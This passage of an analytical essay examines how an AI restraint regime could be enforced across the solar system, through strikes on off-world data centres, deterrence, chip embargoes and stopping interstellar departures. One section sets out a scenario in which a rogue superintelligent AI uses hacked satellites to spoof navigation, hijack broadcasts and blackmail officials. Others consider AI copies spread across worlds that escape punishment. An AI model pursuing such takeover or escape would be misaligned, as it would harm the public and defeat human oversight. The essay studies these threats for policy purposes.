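If settlers saw the engine burn that sent a missile from Earth, they would have as much warning of it as of a ship carrying inspectors. They could use those months to prepare a defence, such as scattering gravel in the missile's path near Mars, where a one-kilogram stone would hit it with the energy of nearly four kilograms of TNT. The attacker could counter with decoys and many small warheads, so neither side could be sure of the result.

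Settlers could also protect their computers by burying them. A 100-tonne missile arriving at 5.7 kilometres a second would leave a crater tens of metres across, and computers 100 metres underground would survive the impact. A large site would still have weak points on the surface. Settlers could not bury or easily armour the radiators of a one-gigawatt data centre, and its chips would overheat soon after an attacker broke the radiators.

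A small site could manage without radiators for a while by using its waste heat to melt buried ice, which is plentiful on Mars. It would then have nothing on the surface for a missile to hit. A thousand H100 chips could break the draft treaty's limit in 12 days. If a nuclear reactor powered them, the chips and reactor would together give off about three megawatts of heat, enough in 12 days to melt roughly 9,300 tonnes of ice, a block about 22 metres on each side.

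An enforcer could avoid the long flight by keeping weapons in orbit around Mars. A projectile dropped from low orbit would carry as much energy as almost one and a half times its own mass in TNT, and a satellite in polar orbit passes over every place on Mars about twice a day. But Townsend regards weapons that fire from space at the ground as the most destabilising kind. They give the people below almost no time to react, and they are easy to destroy, so in a crisis each side would have to use its weapons or risk losing them. A settlement under such satellites would have a strong reason to shoot them down before starting a forbidden project, and perhaps even if it planned none.

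Hacking is the only attack that could reach Mars from Earth in minutes, and it need not kill anyone. In 2022 Russian military hackers entered the network of the satellite company Viasat through a ground station in Turin and knocked out tens of thousands of terminals. Many space systems have similar weaknesses, because engineers cannot easily replace old hardware in orbit. Hackers could not count on reaching a secret project, though, since its engineers could keep its computers off every network.

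### What a threat needs in order to work

A good threat would make an attack unnecessary. Deterrence by punishment has four requirements, and each is harder to meet in space.

The punisher has to know who broke the rule. That should be easy if inspectors find a forbidden cluster in a registered station. It would be harder if an unknown AI began operating on several worlds at once, or if the culprits had a cover story. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* imagines a company that builds a Dyson swarm while claiming to mine asteroids, but puts the probability that this could work at only about 20 per cent. Townsend describes a Russian launch in 2014 after which a supposed piece of debris began to manoeuvre by itself.

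People can also blame an enemy for a natural impact. In 1908 an asteroid exploded over Siberia and flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of forest. The London Review of Books' *Paradoxes of Planetary Defence* points out that the same explosion fifty years later might have set off a nuclear war. Settlements that feared attack by asteroid would need tracking good enough to tell diverted asteroids from natural ones.

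The threat also has to be credible. Settlers might not believe a threat to destroy a habitat of 10,000 people over a training run, but they could easily believe a threat to break a data centre's radiators. A 2026 opinion article on the website of U.S. Space Command argues that governments should demonstrate such abilities in public, with limited tests that leave no debris, because secrecy leads rivals to miscalculate. Goodman gives a reason to doubt this. Because of the security dilemma, a rival may respond to a demonstrated weapon by building its own.

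The punisher must be able to strike back after an attack. Nuclear powers hide submarines in the ocean for this purpose. Earth has oceans, mountains and thousands of possible launch sites, so no small settlement could disarm it with missiles. A superintelligent AI might have a better chance of disarming Earth by hacking its weapons or finding its submarines. A settlement would have fewer places to hide weapons, unless it spread them among the asteroids.

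Finally, the threat has to target something the violator values. Sagan and Ostro pointed out that in 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own means of survival, and they doubted that a nuclear counterstrike would have dissuaded him. Most settlers would care about their air supply and their children. A threat against those would frighten them, but carrying it out would also punish people who had nothing to do with the project.

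### Violators whom punishment may not restrain

A short calculation shows which violators a threat would deter. Let *q* be the chance, as the violators see it, that Earth stops the project and punishes them. Let *G* be what they expect to gain from success and *C* what the punishment would cost them. Suppose that success would put them beyond anyone's reach. They expect to lose by trying only if

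$$(1 - q)\,G < q\,C, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{G}{G + C}$$

Settlers who wanted cheaper labour and feared losing their homes might see the punishment for breaking the limits as ten times as bad as the gain was good. A 10 per cent chance of getting caught would then be enough to deter them. If the gain and the punishment mattered equally to them, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent.

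A group that expected its AI to give it control of the solar system might think success 99 times as good as punishment would be bad, and would go ahead unless it thought the chance of failure was above 99 per cent. Deterrence depends on the group's own estimate of its chances, even if that estimate is wrong. Earth could deter such a group only by convincing it that the project would almost certainly fail, which requires early detection and forces nearby.

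An AI with copies elsewhere is hard to deter for a different reason. If Earth destroyed one data centre, the AI would lose some hardware and carry on, so *C* would be close to zero and *q* would have to be close to 100 per cent. Threatening the settlers around it would help only if the AI cared about them or still needed their work. Earth might do better to threaten the AI's goals, if anyone knew them. An AI that doubted it could win might prefer a bargain, but its makers could not rely on that, because the regime exists out of fear that nobody can tell what such a system wants.

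Deterrence should therefore work best against ordinary violators, such as companies looking for profit and governments that expect to stay in office, and worst against the people and machines that an AI restraint regime would most need to stop.

### Settlements that can strike Earth

A settlement that could destroy a city on Earth might also deter Earth from enforcing limits on AI. North Korea's neighbours objected strongly to its nuclear programme, but its artillery could already hit Seoul, and no country attacked it.

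Whether Earth should give way depends on how dangerous officials think the forbidden project is. Suppose a raid would certainly stop the project, but the settlers would destroy a city of 10 million people in revenge. The raid would save lives on average if the project would otherwise have more than about a 1 in 800 chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence put the danger far above that. But few governments would sacrifice a city based on a disputed estimate. The case for the raid would also be much weaker if it were likely to fail.

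The settlers' threat would also need to be believable, since Earth could destroy them in return. They would be most likely to carry it out if they thought they were about to lose everything anyway. An enforcer could lower that risk by attacking only the computers and making clear that it would leave the settlement alone. Distance makes this assurance harder to give, because settlers who saw 20 ships approaching would have to decide how to respond before they knew whether the ships carried inspectors, soldiers or bombs.

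### What an AI could do with satellites alone

A rogue AI might also try to use space against Earth directly. In 2026, a writer with a background in space science examined how much power a superintelligent AI could seize if it controlled only space hardware. In the scenario, the AI had hacked several hundred to several thousand commercial satellites from about 10 to 15 operators. It had no robots, factories or helpers on the ground, and could do only simple tasks online. The writer left out military satellites, judging them too well protected.

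Such an AI could send false navigation signals that ground aircraft and disrupt mobile phone networks, which need precise timing. It could also hijack satellite television in regions that rely on it, or watch officials from orbit and blackmail them. The writer concluded that it could easily cause disruption and coerce people to some extent, and might briefly control a few limited areas.

An attacker that controlled satellites could not take over the world, because it could not replace the ones governments destroyed and its position would only get worse. Four countries have shot down satellites in tests. People on the ground could switch to undersea cables, which carry most of the world's communications, and to atomic clocks, some of which keep time well enough for months without GPS. One estimate puts the cost of a complete GPS outage at about $1 billion a day for the United States, roughly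 a tenth of the daily cost of the COVID-19 pandemic there.

This result is reassuring about today's satellites, but we can infer little from it about an AI with its own industry, because the argument depends on the AI being unable to make replacements. An AI that ran chip factories and shipyards on Mars could replace its losses, and could use asteroids or fast missiles, which the scenario did not include. Even near Earth, the writer expected satellites to matter most in supporting other kinds of attack, such as by helping to choose where and when to release a biological weapon.

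### Where force would work

The table gives a judgement for each kind of target, assuming an enforcer knows where the site is and can get a weapon there before the project finishes.

| Target | Could force stop it? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed data centre in open space | Yes, unless it has strong defences | A quarrel with the government that registered it |
| Large data centre on a planet, away from people | Probably, by hitting its radiators or power supply | Settlers may rebuild it deeper |
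| Data centre inside a town or habitat | Yes, but many people could die | Revenge, and sympathy for the violators elsewhere |
| Small underground site, or chips spread over many sites | Seldom | Repeated attacks on people who may be innocent |
| Site in a settlement that can strike Earth | Perhaps | War between planets |
| Finished AI with copies on several worlds | No, unless the enforcer finds every copy | An AI that has a reason to fight back |

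Interdiction therefore looks most practical against large, uncrewed sites in open space, which are also the easiest for telescopes to find. A regime could make interdiction easier by requiring large computers to stay out of towns, similar to Plan A's proposal for data centres on Earth. If a settlement then moved its data centre into a town, the move would be a warning before the settlement had trained anything.

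A young settlement would have few defences and no way to hit Earth. Officials on Earth who expected to lose control of Mars in twenty years might therefore prefer to attack now, over a small or suspected violation. Settlers could foresee this and arm themselves early, but weapons they built for protection would look from Earth like preparation for breaking the rules.

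## How long Earth could withhold the hardware

Officials could stop sending supplies to a settlement that still depended on Earth, and so might not need to attack it. An embargo would cost less than a raid and give settlers less reason to shoot. Withholding chips would harm bystanders much less than withholding food or parts for air systems. A chip embargo would work only while the settlement could not make its own chips, and only after the ones it already had wore out.

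### What an advanced chip needs

Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on a piece of silicon the size of a large postage stamp. TSMC prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that can do this. Inside, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning them into a hot gas that gives off the light. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss then focus it. Each machine weighs about 180 tonnes, contains more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers, and draws over a megawatt of power.

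The materials are almost as specialised. Chip-grade silicon must be at least 99.9999999 per cent pure. Manufacturers melt it in crucibles of very pure quartz, most of which comes from mines around one town in North Carolina. A few Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive coatings, and three companies make nearly all the advanced memory. Factories print chips on discs called wafers, and each wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months.

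Most countries cannot do this, and even experienced companies need years to do it somewhere new. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, although it could buy every machine it needed and fly in its own engineers. China has spent more than a decade and tens of billions of dollars trying to become self-sufficient in chips. Its engineers reportedly completed a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine in 2025, but by the end of that year they had not made a working chip with it.

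So few suppliers exist that a handful of governments could enforce an embargo, but only if all of them took part. If China learned to make advanced chips and competed with the United States for influence on Mars, either country might supply a settlement that the other was trying to cut off.

### Computers launched from Earth

Companies have already started putting AI chips in orbit. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a spacecraft carrying one H100 in November 2025. In Murphy's interview *Forecast 2050*, Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, says the company has used the chip to train a model, which he calls the first trained in space.

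Google followed with Project Suncatcher. Beals (2026) announced the launch on 1 October in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*. On 30 October he reported, in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, that a data-centre chip in orbit had answered a prompt for the first time. The answer was a haiku, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026). The satellite carries four of Google's AI chips (TPUs) and generates up to one kilowatt. It can run only one chip at a time, for 15 to 20 minutes, before it has to cool down. One TPU performs roughly as many operations a second as an H100, so even without pauses it would need more than 30 years to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

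Planned deployments are much larger. Google intends to launch two linked satellites in 2027. Google's *We're partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* gives early 2029 as the target for satellites that each have roughly the capacity of a data-centre rack. Nvidia's current racks hold 72 chips, all more powerful than an H100, so one such satellite would probably exceed the 16-chip threshold above which the draft treaty requires monitoring.

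SpaceX has asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites (Fortune, 2026). They would orbit 500 to 2,000 kilometres up (ISS Tracker, *SpaceX files plans for million-satellite orbital data center constellation*). The FCC has accepted the application for filing (Ex Terra, *SpaceX Files Application for Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center System*), but that only starts the review. The company expects to start deploying them as early as 2028 (WXXI News, *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*, 2026).

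Launch prices are one obstacle. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Google's technical paper on the project, that launching a satellite like SpaceX's Starlink costs about $14,700 per kilowatt of power per year of its life. This assumes a Falcon 9 price of $3,600 per kilogram. At $200 per kilogram, the figure would fall to $810, comparable to the $570 to $3,000 that American data centres spend on power. The calculation omits the cost of the chips and much of the cost of the satellites. Launch prices have fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total mass SpaceX has launched. If that continues, they would reach $200 per kilogram around 2035, after roughly 1,800 flights of SpaceX's new Starship rocket.

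Heat is another constraint. Information Age's *Pings in space* reports that Google's chips can give off more than 100,000 watts per square metre, while radiators shed only about 300. At that rate, a 120-kilowatt rack would need 400 square metres of radiator, about one and a half times the area of a tennis court.

Orbital computers are also poorly suited to large training runs for now, because training on many chips requires very fast links between them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose flying 81 satellites in a cluster two kilometres wide, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart, so that lasers could carry about 10 terabits a second between them. Commercial laser links manage at most 100 gigabits a second, a hundredth of that, though a laboratory test reached 800 gigabits a second in each direction. The Vanguard USA cites reports that Starcloud will run models on single satellites and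 that SpaceX's satellites will be too far apart to share work effectively.

Radiation causes errors, which are more serious in training than in answering questions. Google's researchers put a TPU in a proton beam, and its memory began to malfunction only at almost three times the dose expected over a five-year mission. But particles flipped individual bits without setting off any alarm, and the researchers say they need to study how this affects training. Nobody can replace a failed chip in orbit, so operators would have to launch spares.

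### Why orbit is still within Earth's reach

The philosopher Nayef Al-Rodhan warns in *Space and AI* (Engelsberg Ideas) that computers outside any country's territory may escape meaningful regulation, which could happen if companies registered their satellites in permissive countries. But Starcloud, Google and SpaceX are American companies, and the American government has jurisdiction over any satellites it registers, so it could order the companies to switch those satellites off.

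Satellite data centers also have their customers, ground stations and launch sites on Earth, where regulators could withdraw radio licences or refuse further launches. Google designs its satellites to last five years, so a constellation would shrink quickly without replacements. Shooting it down would be a last resort, because a million satellites would be too many to target and the debris could hit other objects in low orbit, which already number more than 47,000 according to Engadget's *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to send satellite data centers* (2026).

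An AI that had taken over the satellites would not obey a regulator, and it would keep their computing power until they wore out.

### Building with lunar material

The next stage would be to make the heavy parts of a data centre in space and import only the chips. Lunar soil is about 20 per cent silicon by mass and also contains aluminium, iron and titanium. Factories could use the silicon for solar cells and the metals for frames, wiring and radiators. Blue Origin said in 2023 that it had made working solar cells from imitation lunar soil, using silicon that was 99.999 per cent pure. That is pure enough for a solar cell, but it has about 10,000 times the impurities allowed in chip-grade silicon.

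The advantage of manufacturing on the Moon is its weak gravity. Johnston says that moving a spacecraft from the lunar surface to low Earth orbit takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to launch it from Earth. Engadget mentions a SpaceX idea for a giant catapult on the Moon. Johnston expects humanoid robots in spacesuits to begin large-scale lunar manufacturing within ten years. He runs a company that would benefit from such manufacturing, and as of late 2026 nobody has operated a factory on the Moon.

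If settlers made their own panels and radiators, Earth could still stop their data centres from growing by withholding chips, but the embargo would be weaker because settlers would need far less cargo from Earth. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 1,000 chips in finished servers weigh about 16 tonnes. If settlers could assemble everything else, smugglers would need to carry only the silicon, which weighs about 3 grams for one H100 and its memory. The silicon for 100,000 processors would weigh about 300 kilograms, and a smuggler could hide it in an ordinary shipment. Counting chips as they left the factory would therefore work better than searching rockets.

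The Moon would also be a difficult place to start a chip industry. Its vacuum would help, because extreme ultraviolet light cannot travel through air, but its soil contains very little of the carbon and nitrogen needed to make the chemicals used in chipmaking. Mars has both in its atmosphere, and it has plenty of water. A settlement there is therefore more likely to become independent, and it would also be harder to police because it is much farther from Earth.

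### How many people independence would take

Estimates of the population an independent settlement would need differ widely, partly because they measure different things. In 2020 the French researcher Jean-Marc Salotti calculated that 110 people could be enough to survive on Mars if they shared work efficiently and kept their technology simple. Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, talks of a million people for a city that would survive if ships from Earth stopped coming. The novelist Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that maintaining present-day technology takes between 100 million and a billion people.

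The number of people needed to make chips supports the higher figures. TSMC and ASML alone employ more than 120,000 people, and both rely on thousands of other companies. A million settlers who also had to grow food, maintain air supplies and teach children could hardly staff every trade involved.

In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith argue that settlement advocates underestimate these problems, and that people should wait until they can send a very large settlement at once. Nobody knows, for example, whether people can have healthy children in Martian gravity. Skran (2024), in *Critique of "A City on Mars" and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement*, quotes their judgement that the present age is "simply not golden enough" to produce an independent economy on Mars.

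Skran, who campaigns for settlement, replies that private companies have already begun to cut costs dramatically and that waiting will not produce the necessary technology. But he wants an economically self-sustaining industry in low Earth orbit within ten years and another reaching to the Moon over the following 50, and he expects a self-supporting civilisation across the inner solar system only hundreds of years later. If either side is right, Earth could withhold chips for a century or more.

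### Machines instead of people

Those estimates assume that people do the work. In 1980 a NASA study described a 100-tonne robotic factory on the Moon that could build a copy of itself in a year, though some difficult parts, such as electronics, might have to come from Earth. In 2013 Philip Metzger and his colleagues calculated that 12 tonnes of machinery, landed over about 20 years, could grow into a self-sufficient industry of 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots. Their plan was to import electronics at first and gradually make more of them on the Moon. Nobody has built anything like either system, and simple models make small industries look much easier than they would be in practice, where machines break down and materials are impure.

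Advanced AI would make a shorter path to chipmaking more plausible. Much of the difficulty of chip manufacturing comes from the knowledge it requires, which engineers acquire over whole careers. If AI systems had that knowledge, a settlement could copy the systems instead of training 100,000 specialists, and robots could work without food, air or schools. Settlers would still have to build the chipmaking equipment and the machines needed to make it. TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that setting up production takes years even when the knowledge and equipment are available.

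An AI restraint regime would therefore affect how long its own embargo lasted. If the governments in Plan A let their expert-level systems run factories on Mars, for example, they would help make Mars independent.

Settlers would not need to match TSMC's newest factories, either. In 2010 Nvidia sold a chip, made by TSMC without extreme ultraviolet light, that performed about 10^12 operations a second and drew 225 watts. A million of them would perform roughly as many operations a second as 1,000 H100s, though with more digits per number, and could in theory pass the draft treaty's limit in about 12 days. If every chip worked, a million would take some 10,000 wafers, which a large factory can process in weeks. The chips would draw 225 megawatts, compared with about one for the H100s, so their heat would make the site much easier to find. A 2010-style factory still needs thousands of specialised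 inputs, but settlers could have one many years before a modern one.

### How fast a self-copying industry would grow

Suppose that robots on the Moon start with factories and power plants producing one megawatt of electricity, and that the whole system doubles in size every *D* years. After *t* years it would produce

$$P(t) = 2^{t/D} \text{ megawatts}$$

The world generates an average of about 3.5 million megawatts of electricity, which is a little under 22 doublings from one megawatt. The table shows how many years the lunar industry would take to overtake Earth, depending on how fast Earth's own output grows.

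| Lunar industry doubles every | Earth grows 3% a year | Earth doubles every 5 years | Earth doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11 years | 12 years | 14 years |
| 1 year | 23 years | 27 years | 43 years |
| 2 years | 48 years | 72 years | Never |
| 5 years | 138 years | Never | Never |

If the lunar industry doubled every year while Earth's grew by 3 per cent a year, the lunar industry would produce one gigawatt after ten years, less than a thousandth of Earth's output. It would pass a tenth of Earth's output only about three and a half years before overtaking it. A gigawatt is enough for a data centre the size of today's largest, so a rogue project would not have to wait until the lunar industry rivalled Earth's.

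The example assumes that the doubling time never changes, that nothing wears out faster than robots can replace it, and that sunlight, ore and ways of shedding heat never run short. It also assumes that nobody interferes and that the industry can make every part it needs. If 4 per cent of the mass it added had to come from Earth, a 100-tonne industry would need 4 tonnes of imports in its first year. In its tenth year, when it grew from 51,200 to 102,400 tonnes, it would need about 2,050. Officials could halt the growth at any point by refusing to send that 4 per cent, though existing machines would keep working until they broke.

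An essay on rivalry in space applies the same arithmetic to a Dyson swarm. The writer divides the contest for the long-term future into three stages, for control of Earth, then of the Sun's energy, then of the galaxy. Whoever began a swarm first would be expensive to catch, because the swarm's own power would speed up its construction. In the writer's model, the first builder's solar collectors cover 80 times their original area after four years. If the first builder spent $500 million to start, a rival who noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to draw level. By the writer's own subjective estimate, a swarm would take 20 to 60 years to finish.

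One reader objected that the same technology would speed up growth on Earth, since robots that could build self-copying factories in space could also build them on the ground. Every country with such robots would race to use them, and none would let a rival start a year early. The writer answered that a weaker country might still pull ahead by investing heavily in space while stronger ones competed on Earth, whose resources are tiny compared with the Sun's. Another reader thought today's space companies were so far from self-copying factories that building them would take an effort larger than Apollo, which nobody could keep secret.

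The objection does count against the idea that a small settlement would suddenly dwarf Earth. As the table shows, the settlement may never catch up if Earth grows equally fast. But an embargo works only while the settlement needs imports such as chips, whichever economy is larger. A settlement with a thousandth of Earth's output could ignore an embargo if it made everything it needed. Growth on Earth would give the regime more ships and weapons, but it could not restore the regime's control over chips. If the regime banned self-copying factories on Earth but failed to prevent them elsewhere, Earth would also lack the growth that the objection assumes.

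### Chips already delivered

How long a settlement could hold out would depend on how quickly its chips failed. In 2024 Meta reported about 220 faults in processors or their memory during 54 days of training an AI model on 16,384 H100 chips. If every fault had ruined a chip, about 9 per cent would fail each year. Some faults disappear after a restart, so the true loss is probably lower.

If 9 per cent of its chips failed each year, a settlement with 1,000 H100s would have about 620 after five years and 390 after ten. Before they all failed, the chips could in theory perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, which is more than 300 times the draft treaty's limit and about 16 times the estimated computation used to train GPT-4. Settlers could also keep spares in storage, where chips wear out much more slowly. Radiation would not stop them, because the dose on the Martian surface is about a twentieth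 of what Google expects in orbit, and a few metres of soil would reduce it further.

A finished AI needs far fewer chips to run than to train, so settlers who already had a dangerous model might barely notice an embargo. Against settlers without one, an embargo works best if officials ration chips from the start. If the settlement had a licensed use for 1,000 chips, Earth could send about 90 replacements a year and never let a reserve build up. Expiring licences would let an embargo take effect in days rather than years.

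### Signs that Earth is losing its leverage

Officials could watch several stages in a settlement's development. They would probably overlap, and a settlement might hide some of them.

| Milestone | How officials might notice | What Earth could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Settlers make their own food, air, solar panels and radiators | Shipments become smaller and lighter | Chips, machine tools and many spare parts |
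| They purify silicon to chip grade and grow large crystals | Orders for furnaces and pure quartz; visits by inspectors | Lithography machines, coatings and chips |
| They print working chips, even old-fashioned ones, on imported machines | Chips in local equipment that no factory on Earth made | Advanced chips, and parts for the machines |
| They build a lithography machine from local parts | Orders for lasers and mirrors stop while chip production continues | Advanced chips only |
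| They miss a supply ship and neither ration nor fall behind on repairs | Power use and production stay steady | Almost nothing that matters |

The fourth milestone would be the most important for AI. Until then, Earth could shut a Martian chip factory by withholding spare parts. Afterwards, settlers could make as many old-fashioned chips as their energy allowed, and better ones as they improved their machines. Officials might have trouble telling when settlers had reached this milestone, since orders for parts could also fall because the factory had failed or smugglers were supplying it. An inspector who could open the machines would be able to tell which had happened.

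Earth would have its clearest choice earlier, when a settlement first asked to buy a lithography machine. A government might approve the sale for good reasons, such as letting settlers repair medical equipment without waiting up to 26 months for a launch window. But the sale would also give them a machine to copy, and if they managed to copy it, the regime would have to rely on inspectors, weapons or the settlers' goodwill.

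## Whether anyone could be kept from leaving the solar system

A settlement that could make everything it needed, including chips, could also leave the solar system. A solar-system-bound regime limits AI development within the solar system and lets nobody settle beyond it, so it would fail if a single capable expedition escaped.

The regime could ignore most of what leaves the solar system. Five spacecraft are already on their way out (Pioneer 10 and 11, Voyager 1 and 2, and New Horizons), and none threatens anyone. An expedition becomes dangerous if it can slow down at another star and build things there, including computers. It would need either people with a great deal of equipment or a machine that can copy itself using local rock and sunlight. Officials would therefore have to inspect cargo as well as watch for launches. They could easily recognise a colony ship, but they might miss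 a self-copying machine weighing a few grams.

### A ship, a probe and a sail

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that a ship carrying settlers and a factory would weigh thousands of tonnes. It also describes a 15-tonne probe that a fixed launcher would throw at 80 per cent of the speed of light and that would brake with a nuclear fusion rocket. Breakthrough Starshot, announced in 2016, planned to use lasers to push a payload of about a gram on a thin sail towards Alpha Centauri. *The Breakthrough Starshot System Model* (Parkin, 2018) works out the cheapest design for the project. The table assumes a 5,000-tonne crewed ship travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light.

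| Craft | Launch mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Time to Proxima Centauri | Kinetic energy | Time the world takes to generate that much electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed ship | 5,000 tonnes | 1% | 420 years | 2 × 10^19 J | 11 weeks |
| Fusion-powered probe | 15 tonnes | 80% | 5 years | 9 × 10^20 J | 8 years |
| Starshot sail | 3.6 grams | 20% | 21 years | 7 × 10^12 J | 2 seconds |

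The crewed ship would be the easiest to spot. If it accelerated at 0.01 g, it would need almost a year to reach full speed. At the exhaust speed Armstrong and Sandberg assume for fusion, its exhaust would carry about 6,000 gigawatts, nearly twice the world's electricity output. Even if its radiators, at 300 K, gave off only 1 per cent of that as heat, NASA's planned NEO Surveyor telescope could detect the ship from as far as Neptune.

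Police would also have time to act. A missile with twice the ship's acceleration could leave Earth a month after the ship did and hit it ten weeks later, before the ship crossed Neptune's orbit. If the ship started from Neptune, the missile would need about five months. Nobody has built an engine that could power either the ship or the missile.

The probe has a mass of only 15 tonnes, but it would need an enormous launcher. Even at a million times Earth's gravity, accelerating the probe would take a launcher six million kilometres long, 16 times the distance to the Moon. Lasers or particle beams could replace the launcher, but they would need at least as much energy.

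But fugitives would not need to travel so fast. At a tenth of light speed, a fusion rocket with the same exhaust could launch itself and stop at its destination, using about ten kilograms of fuel for every kilogram that arrived. A 15-tonne rocket of this kind would be over 300 times dimmer than the crewed ship, and NEO Surveyor could not detect it beyond 2 or 3 AU.

The sail would be the hardest to stop after launch. In Parkin's design, an array of lasers on the ground about 2.7 kilometres across would push a sail 4.1 metres wide for nine minutes, with a peak power of about 200 gigawatts. Each launch would use roughly as much electricity as the world generates in a minute, worth $6 million. The sail would pass Neptune's orbit 21 hours later, too small and cold for any telescope to follow. If the array were on another world, a telescope that scanned each part of the sky every week or two would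 probably miss the launch.

However, a Starshot sail could not found a colony, because it has no way to stop and its payload is too small. In 2017 the astronomers René Heller and Michael Hippke calculated that an extremely light sail could use the light of Alpha Centauri's stars to brake, if it arrived at no more than 4.6 per cent of light speed. Nobody can yet make such a sail, or a self-copying machine light enough for it to carry. For now, then, any craft that could start a colony would be too conspicuous to leave unseen. A ban would become much harder to enforce if engineers learned to make very small self-copying machines.

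### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will learn to make them. Their paper asks how hard it would be to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach, and finds that the energy would be trivial for a civilisation that used most of its star's light. The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- People can eventually build anything that nature builds, including machines that copy themselves, and can automate any task.
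- The machine that arrives weighs 30 grams, including the AI that controls it.
- Robots take apart the planet Mercury and turn half of it into a Dyson swarm, which converts a third of the Sun's output into useful energy.
- Launchers pass on at least half of the energy they use to the probes.
- Rockets powered by fission, fusion or antimatter can brake the probes at close to the efficiency that theory allows.
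- Dust between galaxies is so sparse that two probes per galaxy are enough at 80 per cent of light speed, and 40 at 99 per cent.

Robots would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The energy from each batch of collectors would help dig up material for the next, and Mercury would be gone after 31 years. The swarm of collectors could then launch 1.5 billion fusion-braked probes, two for each of about 760 million galaxies, with six hours of its output. Slower fission probes could reach 116 million galaxies, and antimatter probes could reach about 4 billion.

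The result depends heavily on the mass of the machine. A 1980 design for a self-copying probe weighed 500 tonnes and took 500 years to make a copy. With 500-tonne machines, the fusion launches would take 11,400 years instead of six hours. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. If large dust particles were ten times as common, probes would have difficulty getting beyond the Milky Way's nearest neighbours.

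These doubts would not help much in enforcing a ban, because fugitives would need only one probe and one nearby star. Launching a single 15-tonne probe at 80 per cent of light speed would use 14 millionths of a second of the swarm's output, too little for officials monitoring its energy use to notice.

### Whether launch sites would stay scarce

Defenders of a ban can answer that until somebody has a Dyson swarm, only a few governments and companies could build a starship or a launch laser. Officials could watch those few the way MIRI and the AI Futures Project propose watching chip factories.

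That holds today. Parkin's estimate of $8 billion for the Starshot laser assumes that lasers will cost one cent per watt. At a dollar per watt, the price he assumes for a smaller system, the lasers alone would cost about $200 billion. The project has also stalled. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* quotes its director saying that it is "on hold" and reports that it has no more funding. James Benford objects in Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026) that the project was paused in 2024, not cancelled, and that its first phase met its goal of finding out whether the main obstacles had credible solutions. The project's papers on laser arrays, sail materials and sending data home, which Benford reviews in *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026), would remain useful to anyone who wanted to continue the work.

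Smaller systems are already projected to cost much less. Parkin calculated that a $517 million laser could push a sail 19 centimetres wide to 1 per cent of light speed, with $8,000 of energy per launch. Parkin (2022), in *Cost-Optimal Laser-Accelerated Lightsails*, found that drawing up to five gigawatts from the electricity grid, instead of storing all the energy first, could make the laser for a small mission up to 100,000 times cheaper. A $610 million laser could then send a 10-kilogram craft through the solar system at 63 AU a year. That craft would take more than 4,000 years to reach Proxima Centauri, but scientists and companies would have good reasons to want the laser.

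Governments would probably license the largest lasers anyway, because such lasers would make powerful weapons. In theory, the Starshot array could light a spot about 200 metres wide on Mars, 1.5 AU away, at thousands of times the intensity of sunlight near Earth. An enforcer with such an array could also use it against departing ships. Smaller lasers would be harder to restrict, and settlers could link many of them.

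Possible launch sites would also multiply as industry grew. Lunar factories that began with one megawatt of power and doubled it every year could run the Starshot laser continuously after 19 years. After 26 years, one year's energy output could launch a 15-tonne probe at 80 per cent of light speed. By then several companies might own factories that large. Officials would have to inspect thousands of ordinary power plants, lasers and fusion engines, because any of them might help somebody leave.

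### Catching an early ship

A regime that failed to stop a ship from leaving might still be able to correct this. JordanStone expects faster ships to overtake an early, slow one, and he doubts that the first settlers would hurry on to further stars. A later expedition could therefore invite them to join whatever system of government Earth had developed by then.

If a ship travelling at speed *v*₁ has a head start of *L* years over a pursuer travelling at *v*₂, the pursuer catches it at a distance of

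$$d = L \, \frac{v_1 v_2}{v_2 - v_1}$$

Suppose a ship left at 1 per cent of light speed and a pursuer followed 50 years later at 10 per cent. The pursuer would catch up 5.6 years after its own launch, about 0.56 light-years from the Sun, which is inside the Oort cloud and about an eighth of the way to Proxima Centauri. If the first ship travelled at 5 per cent instead, it would reach Proxima Centauri after 84 years, eight years before the pursuer.

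| Fugitives' speed | Arrival at Proxima Centauri | Latest departure for a pursuer at 10% | Latest departure for a pursuer at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of light speed | After 420 years | 378 years later | 415 years later |
| 5% | After 84 years | 42 years later | 79 years later |
| 20% | After 21 years | Too slow to arrive first | 16 years later |

Overtaking therefore works well against the slowest ships, which are also the easiest to stop before they leave. Overtaking also depends on technology continuing to improve. JordanStone imagines a pursuit after AI has transformed engineering, but a regime that held AI back might not have much faster ships in 50 years.

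A ship that had switched off its engines would also be hard to find. If it changed its sideways speed by 10 kilometres a second soon after leaving, it would be about 100 AU from its expected position 50 years later. Pursuers who knew which star it was heading for would find it easier to fly there and wait. They would then have to persuade or overpower people who had lived by their own rules for generations, and they would be several light-years from help.

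### No clear edge

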